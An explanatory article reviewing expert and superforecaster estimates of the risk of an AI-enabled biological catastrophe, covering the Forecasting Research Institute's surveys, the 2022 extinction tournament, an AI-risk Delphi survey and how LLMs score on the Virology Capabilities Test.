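# Expert and superforecaster estimates of the risk of an AI-enabled biological catastrophe

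## What is being estimated, and who is asked

Researchers estimate the risk of an AI-enabled biological catastrophe by asking for probabilities from biologists and biosecurity specialists, and from generalists with a good forecasting record. In the main study of this kind, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 generalists how likely it is that a human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked for the same probability under various assumptions about which safeguards would be in place and what large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, would be able to do. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The study came from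 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

AI developers want such numbers because their safety policies depend on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models against such thresholds for biology and publish the findings, as the forum post *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* notes. But these tests measure only what a model can do, and the risk depends on much more. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts by asking how much likelier a major epidemic would be if a trial found that an AI system enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise an influenza virus. The answer depends on how many such people would try, how many of those the authorities would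 stop, and how often a release would spread. Unlike a benchmark score, an estimate in deaths or dollars per year can be compared with the $100 billion that Righetti gives as OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm", or entered in a scheme like the UK government's National Risk Register. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research up to that point, cautions that telling whether an AI system raises biological risk requires both a sound account of how the harm would come about and a robust way to test that account, and that the existing studies were early and often speculative. Asking informed people for probabilities records their judgement of this thin evidence but does not fill the gaps in it.

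### What counts as the event

A later FRI survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), defines "human-caused" epidemics to include those from accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, as well as intentional ones. FRI's short summaries of the 2025 study use the same phrase without defining it, and it seems reasonable, though not certain, to read it the same way. If so, the 0.3% covers accidents as well as bioterrorist attacks. The share from accidents is unknown, and AI might affect them quite differently.

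Other forecasting questions cover different sets of events. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* also includes both accidents and attacks, but it requires an engineered organism, so a natural virus that escaped unaltered from a freezer would not count. Righetti's report is much narrower, covering only attacks by single individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus and leaving attacks by states for separate analysis. His estimate of annual risk should therefore be lower than the one he would give for all human-caused epidemics.

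Forecasts are also hard to score when nobody can settle an outbreak's origin, as with Covid-19. FRI faced this problem in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, in which 169 people forecast dozens of questions about threats to humanity. Williams, writing with FRI about the tournament's biology questions, explains how the question on laboratory leaks will be scored. For every pathogen that kills at least 1,000 people, a panel of experts will estimate the likelihood that it came from a laboratory, and a 30% likelihood will count as 0.3 of an event. A yes-or-no question about human-caused epidemics has no such provision, so each forecaster has to guess how a disputed case would be scored.

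The death toll matters as much as the cause. The 2025 study set its threshold at 100,000 deaths, far fewer than the millions killed by Covid-19. In the XPT, a "catastrophe" meant the death, within a five-year period, of at least 10% of the people alive at its start. With a world population of about eight billion, that is about 800 million deaths, or 8,000 times the 2025 study's threshold. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. A forecaster can consistently hold that an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is fairly likely this century and that extinction by disease is nearly impossible, because to cause extinction an outbreak would have to keep overcoming vaccines, quarantine and distance as the death toll rose.

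The estimates also treat economic damage differently. Parry and colleagues count an outbreak that kills 100,000 people *or* does $1 trillion in damage, which is a slightly easier condition to meet than deaths alone. The definition differs much more in a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. The 272 researchers surveyed gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.3% a year, because it covers several years and dangerous capabilities in general, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A sufficiently expensive cyberattack would seem to qualify. The two figures may partly reflect a real difference in outlook between the people surveyed, but the size of that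 difference can't be worked out from the figures alone.

| Source | What counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | The year 2028 |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | The year 2028 |
| XPT, catastrophe | At least 10% of humanity dead within five years | To 2100 |
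| XPT, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 |
| Righetti | Epidemic from an attack by an individual or very small group | Any one year |
| Survey in Axios | More than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage, from dangerous AI capabilities | To 2030 |

### From one year to many

People often compare an annual probability with a figure for a decade or a century without converting it, which makes the annual risk look small. The risk over a longer period is 1 minus the chance that no such epidemic occurs in any of its years. If the risk is 0.3% in each year, the chance of ten years without an epidemic is 0.997 to the tenth power, or about 97%, which leaves about a 3% chance of at least one in the decade. At 1.5% a year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.985 to the tenth power, or about 86%, which leaves about 14%. In general, an annual risk *p* gives a risk of 1 − (1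 − *p*)ⁿ over *n* years.

Over ten years, multiplying the annual risk by the number of years gives nearly the same results as the formula (3% for an annual risk of 0.3%, and 15% for 1.5%). Over a hundred years, multiplication fails, because an annual risk of 1.5% would become 150%. The formula gives 26% for an annual risk of 0.3% and 78% for 1.5%.

These longer figures assume that the risk stays the same every year. The experts didn't make that assumption; they gave a number for 2028. Someone who expects AI to make pathogens easier to build, or vaccines faster to produce, would not expect the risk in 2060 to be the same as in 2028. The decade figure is a fair way to get a sense of the size of the annual one, but the century figure is much less informative.

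XPT participants did the same calculation for natural disease. Their teams most often estimated that pathogens killing more than 1% of humanity within five years had historically emerged at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, and several calculated that this rate would imply a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most then forecast a lower chance, citing improvements in medicine. The rate's similarity to the 0.3% in the 2025 study is a coincidence, because the XPT teams were counting only natural diseases that killed more than 1% of humanity, which today would be about 80 million people.

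### Baseline, condition and spread

A *baseline estimate* is the probability a forecaster gives with no assumption added about AI or policy. It includes whatever the forecaster already expects of AI, weighted by how likely they think it is, so it is not the risk in a world without AI. A *conditional estimate* is the probability the same person gives on the assumption that a stated event has happened. In the 2025 study, the assumption was typically that LLMs had reached a particular test result in the first quarter of 2026, and forecasters still estimated the probability of an epidemic in 2028.

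A worked example shows how the two fit together. Take an imaginary forecaster whose baseline is 0.3%, whose estimate is 1.5% if the AI capability arrives, and who gives that arrival a 10% chance. The scenario with the capability then contributes 10% of 1.5%, or 0.15 percentage points, which is half the baseline. The other half has to come from the remaining 90% of scenarios, so without the capability this person puts the risk at about 0.17%. The capability multiplies the risk by nine in this person's view, although the published comparison of 1.5% with 0.3% suggests five. The same arithmetic sets a ceiling: anyone who holds both of those numbers cannot think the capability more than 20% likely, or the baseline would have to be higher. (This applies to one person's answers. Group medians need not obey it, because the person in the middle on one question may be somewhere else on the next.)

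A conditional estimate also differs from an estimate of the capability's causal effect. If AI matches expert virologists by early 2026, AI has probably advanced quickly in general, and a forecaster may be responding to everything else that comes with fast progress, including better tools for defence.

The *median* is the middle answer when a group's answers are put in order. Researchers prefer it here because a few high answers can greatly raise an average. If five people answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3%, but the average is about 2.3%, mostly because of the 10% answer. Because the median doesn't show how much the answers vary, one also needs the *interquartile range*, the span that holds the middle half of them. Among the 77 people whom Parry and colleagues surveyed, the median was 0.3% and the interquartile range ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

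Other ranges in this literature look similar but mean something else. FRI's charts of the 2025 results show 95% confidence intervals around the median, which indicate how much the median might change with a different sample of experts. These intervals can be fairly narrow even when individual experts disagree widely. Righetti gives a range of 0.02% to 1.4% around his central estimate of 0.15% for a small-group attack, which reflects only his own uncertainty.

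### Superforecasters and experts

The word "superforecaster" comes from a tournament run between 2011 and 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Six teams put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical events, with questions that looked from some months to a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by Tetlock and his fellow psychologist Barbara Mellers and relied on volunteers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* puts their number at 2,200 to 3,900. It reports that they included a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer, but that everyone was required to have a bachelor's degree and take a battery of tests.

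Organisers wrote each question so that nobody could dispute afterwards whether the event had happened. They scored the answers with the Brier score, a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so a confident mistake is penalised far more than a hesitant one. According to AI Impacts, the project picked out the best 2% each year, called them superforecasters and put them together in teams for the next. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reported that for two years running they did not slip back towards the average, even though many would be expected to, since some had surely been lucky. The superforecasters in the XPT were people from that original group or top performers in later tournaments by Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project. For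 the 2025 study, FRI likewise invited people with strong results in geopolitical tournaments.

"Expert" is a looser term than "superforecaster". According to a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) memo, the experts in the 2025 study included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Of the 46, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, meaning work that physically handles biological materials. Another 11 had a background in biosecurity alone and eight in wet-lab biology alone. The last group may know what it takes to grow a virus but have no particular knowledge of terrorists. The XPT's biorisk experts were 14 people, eight of them graduate students, whom FRI had recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential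 risk. Williams says they should not be treated as representative of the field.

*There is minimal quality data on expert concern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It criticizes the 2025 study because FRI approached some 1,500 experts and only 46 finished, about 3%, after a warning that the survey would take between 5 and 15 hours. The survey that the critic trusts most had 13 respondents. The low response rate in the 2025 study is a good reason not to report the median as what biologists think, but it is less clear which way the answers lean as a result. People who already worry about engineered pandemics might have been more willing to spend the time, but the response rate alone cannot show that they were.

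Researchers ask both experts and superforecasters mainly because there are almost no past cases from which to calculate a probability. Most XPT forecasters counted only attacks that had happened on the scale in question, and for most of the bioweapons questions they found none. The main exception was use by a state with at least 1,000 deaths, where they could point to Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War. A rate of zero over some decades is compatible with a true annual risk of one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. When it announced the XPT results, the Forecasting Research Institute described experts and superforecasters as groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge" about the future. A virologist knows which steps are hard, including those that depend on practical skill. A superforecaster has shown,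 on questions whose outcomes are known, that events they call 10% likely happen roughly 10% of the time.

Both claims are weaker for this question. No virologist has had feedback on forecasts of mass-casualty epidemics, and the superforecasters earned their scores on events that resolved within about a year. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede that ordinary forecasting tournaments, a method Tetlock helped to invent, are poorly suited to such problems because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

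## How far apart experts and superforecasters are

In 2022 the median superforecaster thought human extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times less likely than the median biosecurity expert did. FRI's later surveys cover a smaller and nearer event, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The two groups seem to agree much more closely about that, although FRI's summaries give few details about the superforecasters. In the one survey for which FRI published the spread of answers, individual forecasters differed from each other by a larger factor than the two groups ever did.

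The table below lists the baseline estimates from FRI's surveys, from eleven people who reviewed Righetti's report on small-group attacks, and from a survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the last of these surveys in full. Its figures are means, and all the others are medians.

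| Survey | Event | Horizon | When people answered | Who answered | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | To 2100 | June to October 2022 | Superforecasters and biorisk experts in the main tournament | 4% | 10.25% |
| XPT | Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | To 2100 | 2022, after the tournament | 73 superforecasters, 7 biorisk experts | 0.8% | 3% |
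| XPT | Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people | To 2100 | 2022, after the tournament | 73 superforecasters, 7 biorisk experts | 0.01% | 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 study | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | The year 2028 | December 2024 to February 2025 | 22 superforecasters, 46 experts | "Similar" (no figure in FRI's summaries) | 0.3% |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | The year 2028 | From August 2025 | 30 superforecasters, 47 experts | 0.3% for both groups together | 0.3% for both groups together |
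| Reviewers of Righetti | Attack by at most five people causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths | Any one year | Before publication in 2025 | 5 superforecasters, 6 experts | 0.1% for both groups together | 0.1% for both groups together |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks | Five years to 2030 | September to November 2025 | AI specialists, from a panel of 272 | None recruited | 21%, or 12% with mitigations |

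### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and FRI published the results in 2023. The tournament's pandemic questions covered natural and engineered pathogens but did not mention AI, so AI affected the answers only to the extent that forecasters already expected it to help people build pathogens or fight them.

Biorisk experts give higher estimates than superforecasters, and the ratio between them grows with the severity of the event. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, the median is 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among biorisk experts, about 2.5 times as high. For a catastrophe, meaning at least 10% of humanity dead, the medians are 0.8% and 3%, nearly a fourfold difference. For extinction, they are 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold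 difference.

Experts and superforecasters are much closer on whether an engineered pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity than on whether such a pandemic would go on to kill nearly everyone. The experts' medians imply that a third of these pandemics would do so, while the superforecasters' medians imply one in eighty. These shares are calculated from group medians, so no individual forecaster need have held either set of estimates.

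There is a simple case for the superforecasters' estimates. Even the catastrophe threshold may lie beyond anything in recorded history. According to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, the Black Death killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades. Extinction would be harder still to cause, because a few islands or isolated tribes would probably escape infection. The experts' reasons for disagreeing are less clear, because nobody wrote them down. FRI feared that written arguments about how a disease could kill everyone might help somebody cause one, so it kept the catastrophe and extinction questions out of the main tournament. It put them in short surveys before and after the tournament instead, and didn't ask for reasons.

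Much of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters seems to be about whether deliberate design can make a disease far deadlier than nature does. The experts thought a natural pathogen nearly as likely as an engineered one to kill 1% of humanity (8.14% against 10.25%). But they thought an engineered pathogen three and a half times as likely to cause a catastrophe (3% against 0.85%) and a hundred times as likely to cause extinction (1% against 0.01%). Superforecasters saw much less difference between the two kinds of pathogen. They rated an engineered catastrophe slightly less likely than a natural one (0.8% against 1%), and engineered extinction between five and six times as likely as natural extinction (0.01% against 0.0018%). The experts rated a natural catastrophe slightly less likely than the superforecasters did, so they were not more pessimistic about every risk.

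These results depend on very few experts. Fourteen biorisk experts completed the survey before the tournament, and only seven completed the one after it, which produced the 3% and the 1%. Seven answers are too few to estimate a median precisely. If FRI had drawn seven people at random from the whole field, each would have had an even chance of being above or below the field's true median, and the chance of at least six being on the same side would have been 16 in 128, or 12.5%. A 95% confidence interval would therefore have to run from the lowest of the seven answers to the highest. FRI's sample was also not random, since it looked for experts partly among people who study existential risk.

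The drop from fourteen experts to seven also makes it hard to tell whether the tournament changed anyone's mind. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction by an engineered pathogen fell by about a factor of ten, while the experts' rose slightly. The gap between the groups therefore grew from roughly tenfold to a hundredfold, even though the tournament was meant to encourage persuasion. But the experts' rise may simply reflect which seven stayed, and the two groups never debated this question. They did debate the 1% question at length, and their final answers still differed by more than a factor of two.

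A hundredfold gap was unusual even for the XPT. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The two groups' estimates also span nearly all of the range of older published estimates. The highest that Williams lists is the philosopher Toby Ord's 3.3% chance of existential catastrophe by 2120, and the lowest is Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.01% chance of a similar outcome by 2115. In 2022, both groups thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either a catastrophe or extinction.

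### Where the experts were lower

The XPT also had questions about bioweapons attacks with smaller death tolls, which are closer to what FRI asked later. Forecasters gave the number of attacks they expected by 2050. For attacks with more than 1,000 deaths, Williams reports an expert total of 3.4 (two by terrorists or other non-state groups, 1.4 by states) and a superforecaster total of two. For attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, superforecasters gave the higher estimates. Their medians were 0.038 for non-state groups and 0.15 for states, while the median expert expected none.

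The superforecasters' two medians add up to about 0.19 attacks in 28 years, or roughly 0.7% a year. That is more than double the median expert estimate of 0.3% a year in FRI's 2025 study, even though the XPT question left out accidents. The comparison is rough, because adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the forecasters' totals, and the 0.7% is an average over the years up to 2050. Still, at the death toll used in the later surveys, the XPT shows no sign that superforecasters were less worried than experts.

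An expert median of zero is hard to reconcile with a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen kills at least 800 million people by 2100. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts had in mind a route the questions did not cover, such as a release by an AI system. The experts may also have expected most of the danger to come after 2050. Part of the explanation may be how people answer such questions. Someone who sees a 20% chance of one attack and an 80% chance of none should answer 0.2, but may instead write zero because it is the most likely number. If several experts did that, their median is little help in comparing them with the superforecasters.

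The two groups gave similar forecasts for laboratory accidents. The median expert expected 0.5 escapes with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected 0.68. On questions about states, superforecasters tended to stay nearer the middle of the scale. Both groups estimated what share of an expert panel would agree that a given country had a bioweapons programme at some point before 2050. The median expert said 95% for Russia and 8.5% for the United States, while the median superforecaster said 80% and 30%.

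### The 2025 study

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study were quite different from those in the XPT. Eight of the fourteen XPT experts were graduate students, whereas 78% of the 46 in the new study had a doctorate, according to the institute's memo. The new group's most common fields of study were biology (46%) and medicine (26%). These experts and the 22 superforecasters gave their answers between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article on Wish Pittsburgh.

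The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives no superforecaster baseline to compare with the experts' 0.3%, either in the memo or in its post on the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. FRI reports that the expert median rose from 0.3% to 1.5% under certain assumptions about AI, and adds only that the superforecasters' results were similar. "Similar" could refer to the baseline, the increase or both, and would fit a superforecaster baseline of either 0.2% or 0.5%. It also doesn't show whether the experts gave somewhat higher figures than the superforecasters once they assumed that AI had improved. FRI's summaries also omit the spread of baselines within each group.

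Similar medians would be only weak evidence of agreement in any case, because 22 people is a small sample for a question on which people disagree so much. By the same coin-flip reasoning as for the seven XPT experts, a 95% interval for the median of 22 people runs from the seventh-lowest answer to the seventh-highest, which covers nearly the whole middle half of the group. If answers in the middle half differ by a factor of a hundred or more, a different 22 people could easily have given a median several times higher or lower. Two groups could therefore have similar medians by chance when their views really differ by a factor of five, or very different medians when they really agree.

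Even so, it isn't surprising that the 2022 gap does not reappear. In the XPT, the groups differed by a factor of a hundred on extinction, about four on catastrophe and two and a half on a pathogen that kills 1% of humanity. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is nearly a thousand times smaller than that, so one would expect the groups to differ less. Anyone who expects biotechnology to become steadily more dangerous will also put most of the century's risk after 2028, and disagreement about those later decades doesn't affect a forecast for 2028. FRI had recruited the new experts mostly from biology and biosecurity, and relied less on organisations that study human extinction. Any of these differences could have brought the medians together even if nobody had changed their mind since 2022.

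FRI's next survey provides an indirect check. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, approached FRI in August 2025 about a laboratory trial it was running, and Parry and colleagues then surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They report one baseline for all 77 people, again with a median of 0.3%, which is the 39th-lowest answer. If all 30 superforecasters had answered below 0.3%, that answer would have been the ninth-lowest among the 47 experts, and most of the experts would have been above 0.3%, perhaps far above it. The expert median would then have risen noticeably from the 0.3% recorded in the winter. It's simpler to suppose that the superforecasters' answers fell on both sides of 0.3%, as the experts' did. This inference rests on a pooled number, and the two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, so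 it is evidence only against a large gap, and it isn't conclusive.

### Disagreement between individuals

Individual estimates varied widely, even though the two surveys agree on 0.3%. In the later survey, a quarter of the 77 people put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% (one in 20,000) or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

The smallest toll that meets the definition on deaths alone is 100,000. For an epidemic of that size, an annual probability of 0.005% corresponds to an average of five deaths a year, the median of 0.3% to 300, and 1% to 1,000. Most governments would ignore a threat that causes five deaths a year on average, unless they gave extra weight to large disasters. Over ten years at a constant rate, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 0.05% at the bottom of the range and nearly 10% at the top.

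This 200-fold range is larger than any gap between group medians in the table, including the hundredfold gap on extinction. The gap on catastrophe was less than fourfold. These figures come from different questions, and people generally disagree by larger factors about rarer events, so individual answers on extinction in 2022 may well have varied by more than 200-fold. On the question about 2028, though, knowing whether someone is an expert or a superforecaster would help very little in predicting their answer.

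Combining the two groups doesn't explain the spread either. Parry and colleagues separately report the answers of the 15 people who best predicted the results of Active Site's trial, which was on a related subject. Ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts. Their median was 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range.

Forecasters may disagree partly because each is very unsure of their own estimate. The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's report each gave a low, central and high estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic from a small-group attack. The median central estimate was 0.1%, close to Righetti's 0.15%, but the reviewers had just read his argument and numbers, so this is not independent confirmation. The median low estimate was 0.01% and the median high estimate was 1%, so a typical reviewer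 thought the true figure could be ten times lower or higher than their best guess. With that much uncertainty, it would be odd if 77 people had given similar estimates.

### The survey of AI specialists

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised the survey by Saeri and colleagues as finding a 20% chance that, within five years, AI will either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that could kill millions. On its face, this is much higher than FRI's 0.3% a year.

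Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The panel considered 24 kinds of AI risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no further measures against AI risks; in "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The category closest to a biological attack covers the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. For this category, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was 21% under business as usual (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) and 12% with mitigations. Their mean for a separate category, dangerous AI capabilities, was also 12% with mitigations. The two categories overlap because an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in either.

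FRI's baseline includes no assumptions about policy, so it probably falls between the two scenarios. At 0.3% a year, the risk over five years is about 1.5%. The 12% estimate is eight times that, and the 21% estimate is fourteen times.

Much of the difference could come from the definition. The weapons category includes malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Financial losses of more than $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if nobody died, and so would harm to society on a comparable scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The headline figure of "millions" killed leaves out these alternatives. The financial threshold is a tenth of the $1 trillion that Parry and colleagues used. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion after a pilot because some of the harms they listed cause more than $10 billion in losses every year.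 Their scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, so a panel member who expected a $50 billion cyberattack had to round up or down. Since the panel judged harm over a five-year period, some members may have added up the losses from many attacks.

The threshold for deaths works in the opposite direction, since a million deaths is ten times FRI's 100,000. If FRI's experts are right about epidemics, human-caused epidemics could account for at most about 1.5 of the 21 percentage points, setting aside smaller outbreaks that do $100 billion in damage. The other 19 or so points would have to come from cyberattacks and other weapons. A person could accept both surveys' estimates without contradiction, even though the headline numbers look so different.

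But the breadth of the weapons category cannot be the whole explanation, because the panel gave high estimates for nearly every risk. Under business as usual, it gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. One of them, at 12.8%, was AI systems inadvertently spreading false or misleading information. Even with mitigations, the panel put no risk below 5%. A financial threshold and a few ambiguous categories seem unlikely to produce that pattern on their own.

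The answer format may have contributed to the panel's higher estimate. Members divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A member with no idea what to expect might have put about 20 points on each level, which implies a 20% chance of catastrophe. A member who agreed with the median in FRI's surveys would have had to put almost no points on the catastrophic level. Saeri and colleagues also averaged the answers, so a worried minority could have raised the result well above the panel's median. They report that the panel disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

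The sample also differed from FRI's. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant AI role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, but they did not need to know any biology. They rated only the risks on which they considered themselves knowledgeable, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Some had volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may be more worried than AI experts in general, and that people without a forecasting record may be less accurate than forecasters.

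Saeri and colleagues also describe their panel's estimates as consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That standard is generous, because an order of magnitude below 21% is 2.1%, not far above the 1.5% that FRI's baseline implies over five years. None of this proves that their panel and FRI's experts would agree about epidemics. Testing that would require asking the AI specialists FRI's question, or at least asking them to estimate the risk from biological weapons separately from malware.

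## How the estimates move if AI matches expert virologists

The 0.3% baseline reflects whatever each forecaster already expected of AI. In its 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked participants to estimate the risk under thirteen scenarios in which LLMs had reached a stated level of ability. In the scenario that drew the most attention, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the baseline. About two months after the survey closed, FRI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had evidence that OpenAI's o3 model was already that good. TIME then reported that human-caused pandemics could now be five times more likely than a year earlier. The study gives that conclusion some support, but much less than the headline suggests.

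### Thirteen assumptions about AI

The condition is that LLMs reach the stated result in early 2026, and the forecast is for 2028, so a would-be attacker would have about two years to exploit the new ability, and developers and governments would have the same two years to respond. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) words the condition in two ways. In its memo, LLMs achieve the result in that quarter, but in its online post, somebody runs the evaluation in that quarter, so LLMs could have reached that level long before. A forecaster might reasonably give a higher estimate on the second wording, since attackers would have had more time.

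The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) charts the experts' medians for six of the thirteen scenarios, each with a 95% confidence interval, but gives few of these numbers in the text of its summaries. In the abstract, FRI reports that several other capabilities led to the same 1.5% estimate as matching the best virologist team. In the memo, it also gives a median of 1.25% if AI has enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, a scenario it used to ask how much safeguards would help. For the superforecasters, FRI reports in the summaries only that the results were similar.

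The median expert gave a higher risk if AI matches virologists on a set of written questions (1.5%) than if half of non-experts could make live influenza with an AI system's help (1.25%). This order seems wrong, because the influenza result would show that AI can take untrained people all the way through a difficult laboratory procedure, and matching virologists on written questions shows much less than that. The quarter-point difference may be noise, given only 46 experts, but even equal estimates would need explaining.

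One explanation is that influenza is a single virus, while general skill at virology would help with many viruses, and would help trained biologists as well as beginners. Another is that the experts were reacting to more than skill at virology, because an AI system that beats the best team of virologists would presumably be good at many other things.

Parry and colleagues later asked different people a similar question. The median estimate was 1.3%, assuming that half of the novices in a future laboratory trial would complete its main tasks. Two groups of forecasters therefore gave roughly the same estimate assuming large-scale success by novices, and the 2025 experts gave a slightly higher one when the assumption concerned a written test.

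### What the virology test measures

The written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes its 322 questions. Each presents an experiment, often with an image, and the person or model answering has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio wanted to test tacit knowledge, the practical skill that virologists learn from colleagues and from their own failures.

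To write the questions, SecureBio recruited virologists who had at least a year of graduate-level research experience and averaged almost six. The 68 who contributed drew on their own laboratory work and submitted more than 500 questions, which other experts reviewed and edited without knowing who had written them. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts who could search the web, and removed the ones they could answer. That left 221 questions with an image and 101 with text alone. The test omits general methods of molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

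SecureBio gave each virologist questions matched to their declared specialties, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. When SecureBio compared o3 with each virologist on that virologist's own questions, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) puts o3 at the 95th percentile. About three dozen experts took the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, so perhaps two of them beat o3.

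In May 2026, Hindustan Times reported still higher scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models. The table combines the newspaper's figures with those from SecureBio and AI Frontiers.

| Who answered | Score on the VCT | Share of virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% on average | |
| Novices with LLMs | 28% | |
| GPT-4o | | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | | 67% |
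| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o1 | | 89% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Latest models in May 2026 | 55% to 61% | |

Independent testing supports the overall finding. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests, including the VCT, with ten runs of each test. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists, nearly the same ratio as SecureBio's 43.8% to 22.1%.

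Small differences between published scores mean little, because developers don't all use the same version of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions, 172 of which need images. It uses only the other 107, and warns against treating a text-only result as a score on the full test. It reports that experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, close to the 22.1% SecureBio found with images included, so the images are probably not what made the test hard for virologists.

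SecureBio's explanation for the low human scores is that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve the problem, and individual virologists turned out to be poor at identifying that consensus. LLMs, having trained on the writings of a whole field, were surprisingly good at it. A high score therefore means that a model gives the advice a small panel of specialists would give. This advice is usually useful, but nobody ran experiments to check that it worked. SecureBio also noticed a few cases in which AI systems consistently disagreed with the key, and it is no longer obvious that the key is always right.

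### Why a team is harder to beat

A claim that AI "outperforms virologists" on the VCT usually refers to virologists working alone. Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median virologist, in February 2024, ten months before FRI's survey began. FRI's condition was more demanding because the AI had to match the best of five teams.

A team can pool its members' specialties and discuss a problem, as researchers do in a real laboratory. If individuals do badly mainly because they miss the consensus, a team should get much closer to it and trail an LLM by much less. The best of five teams is a higher standard still, partly because the top-scoring team will tend to have been lucky as well as skilled.

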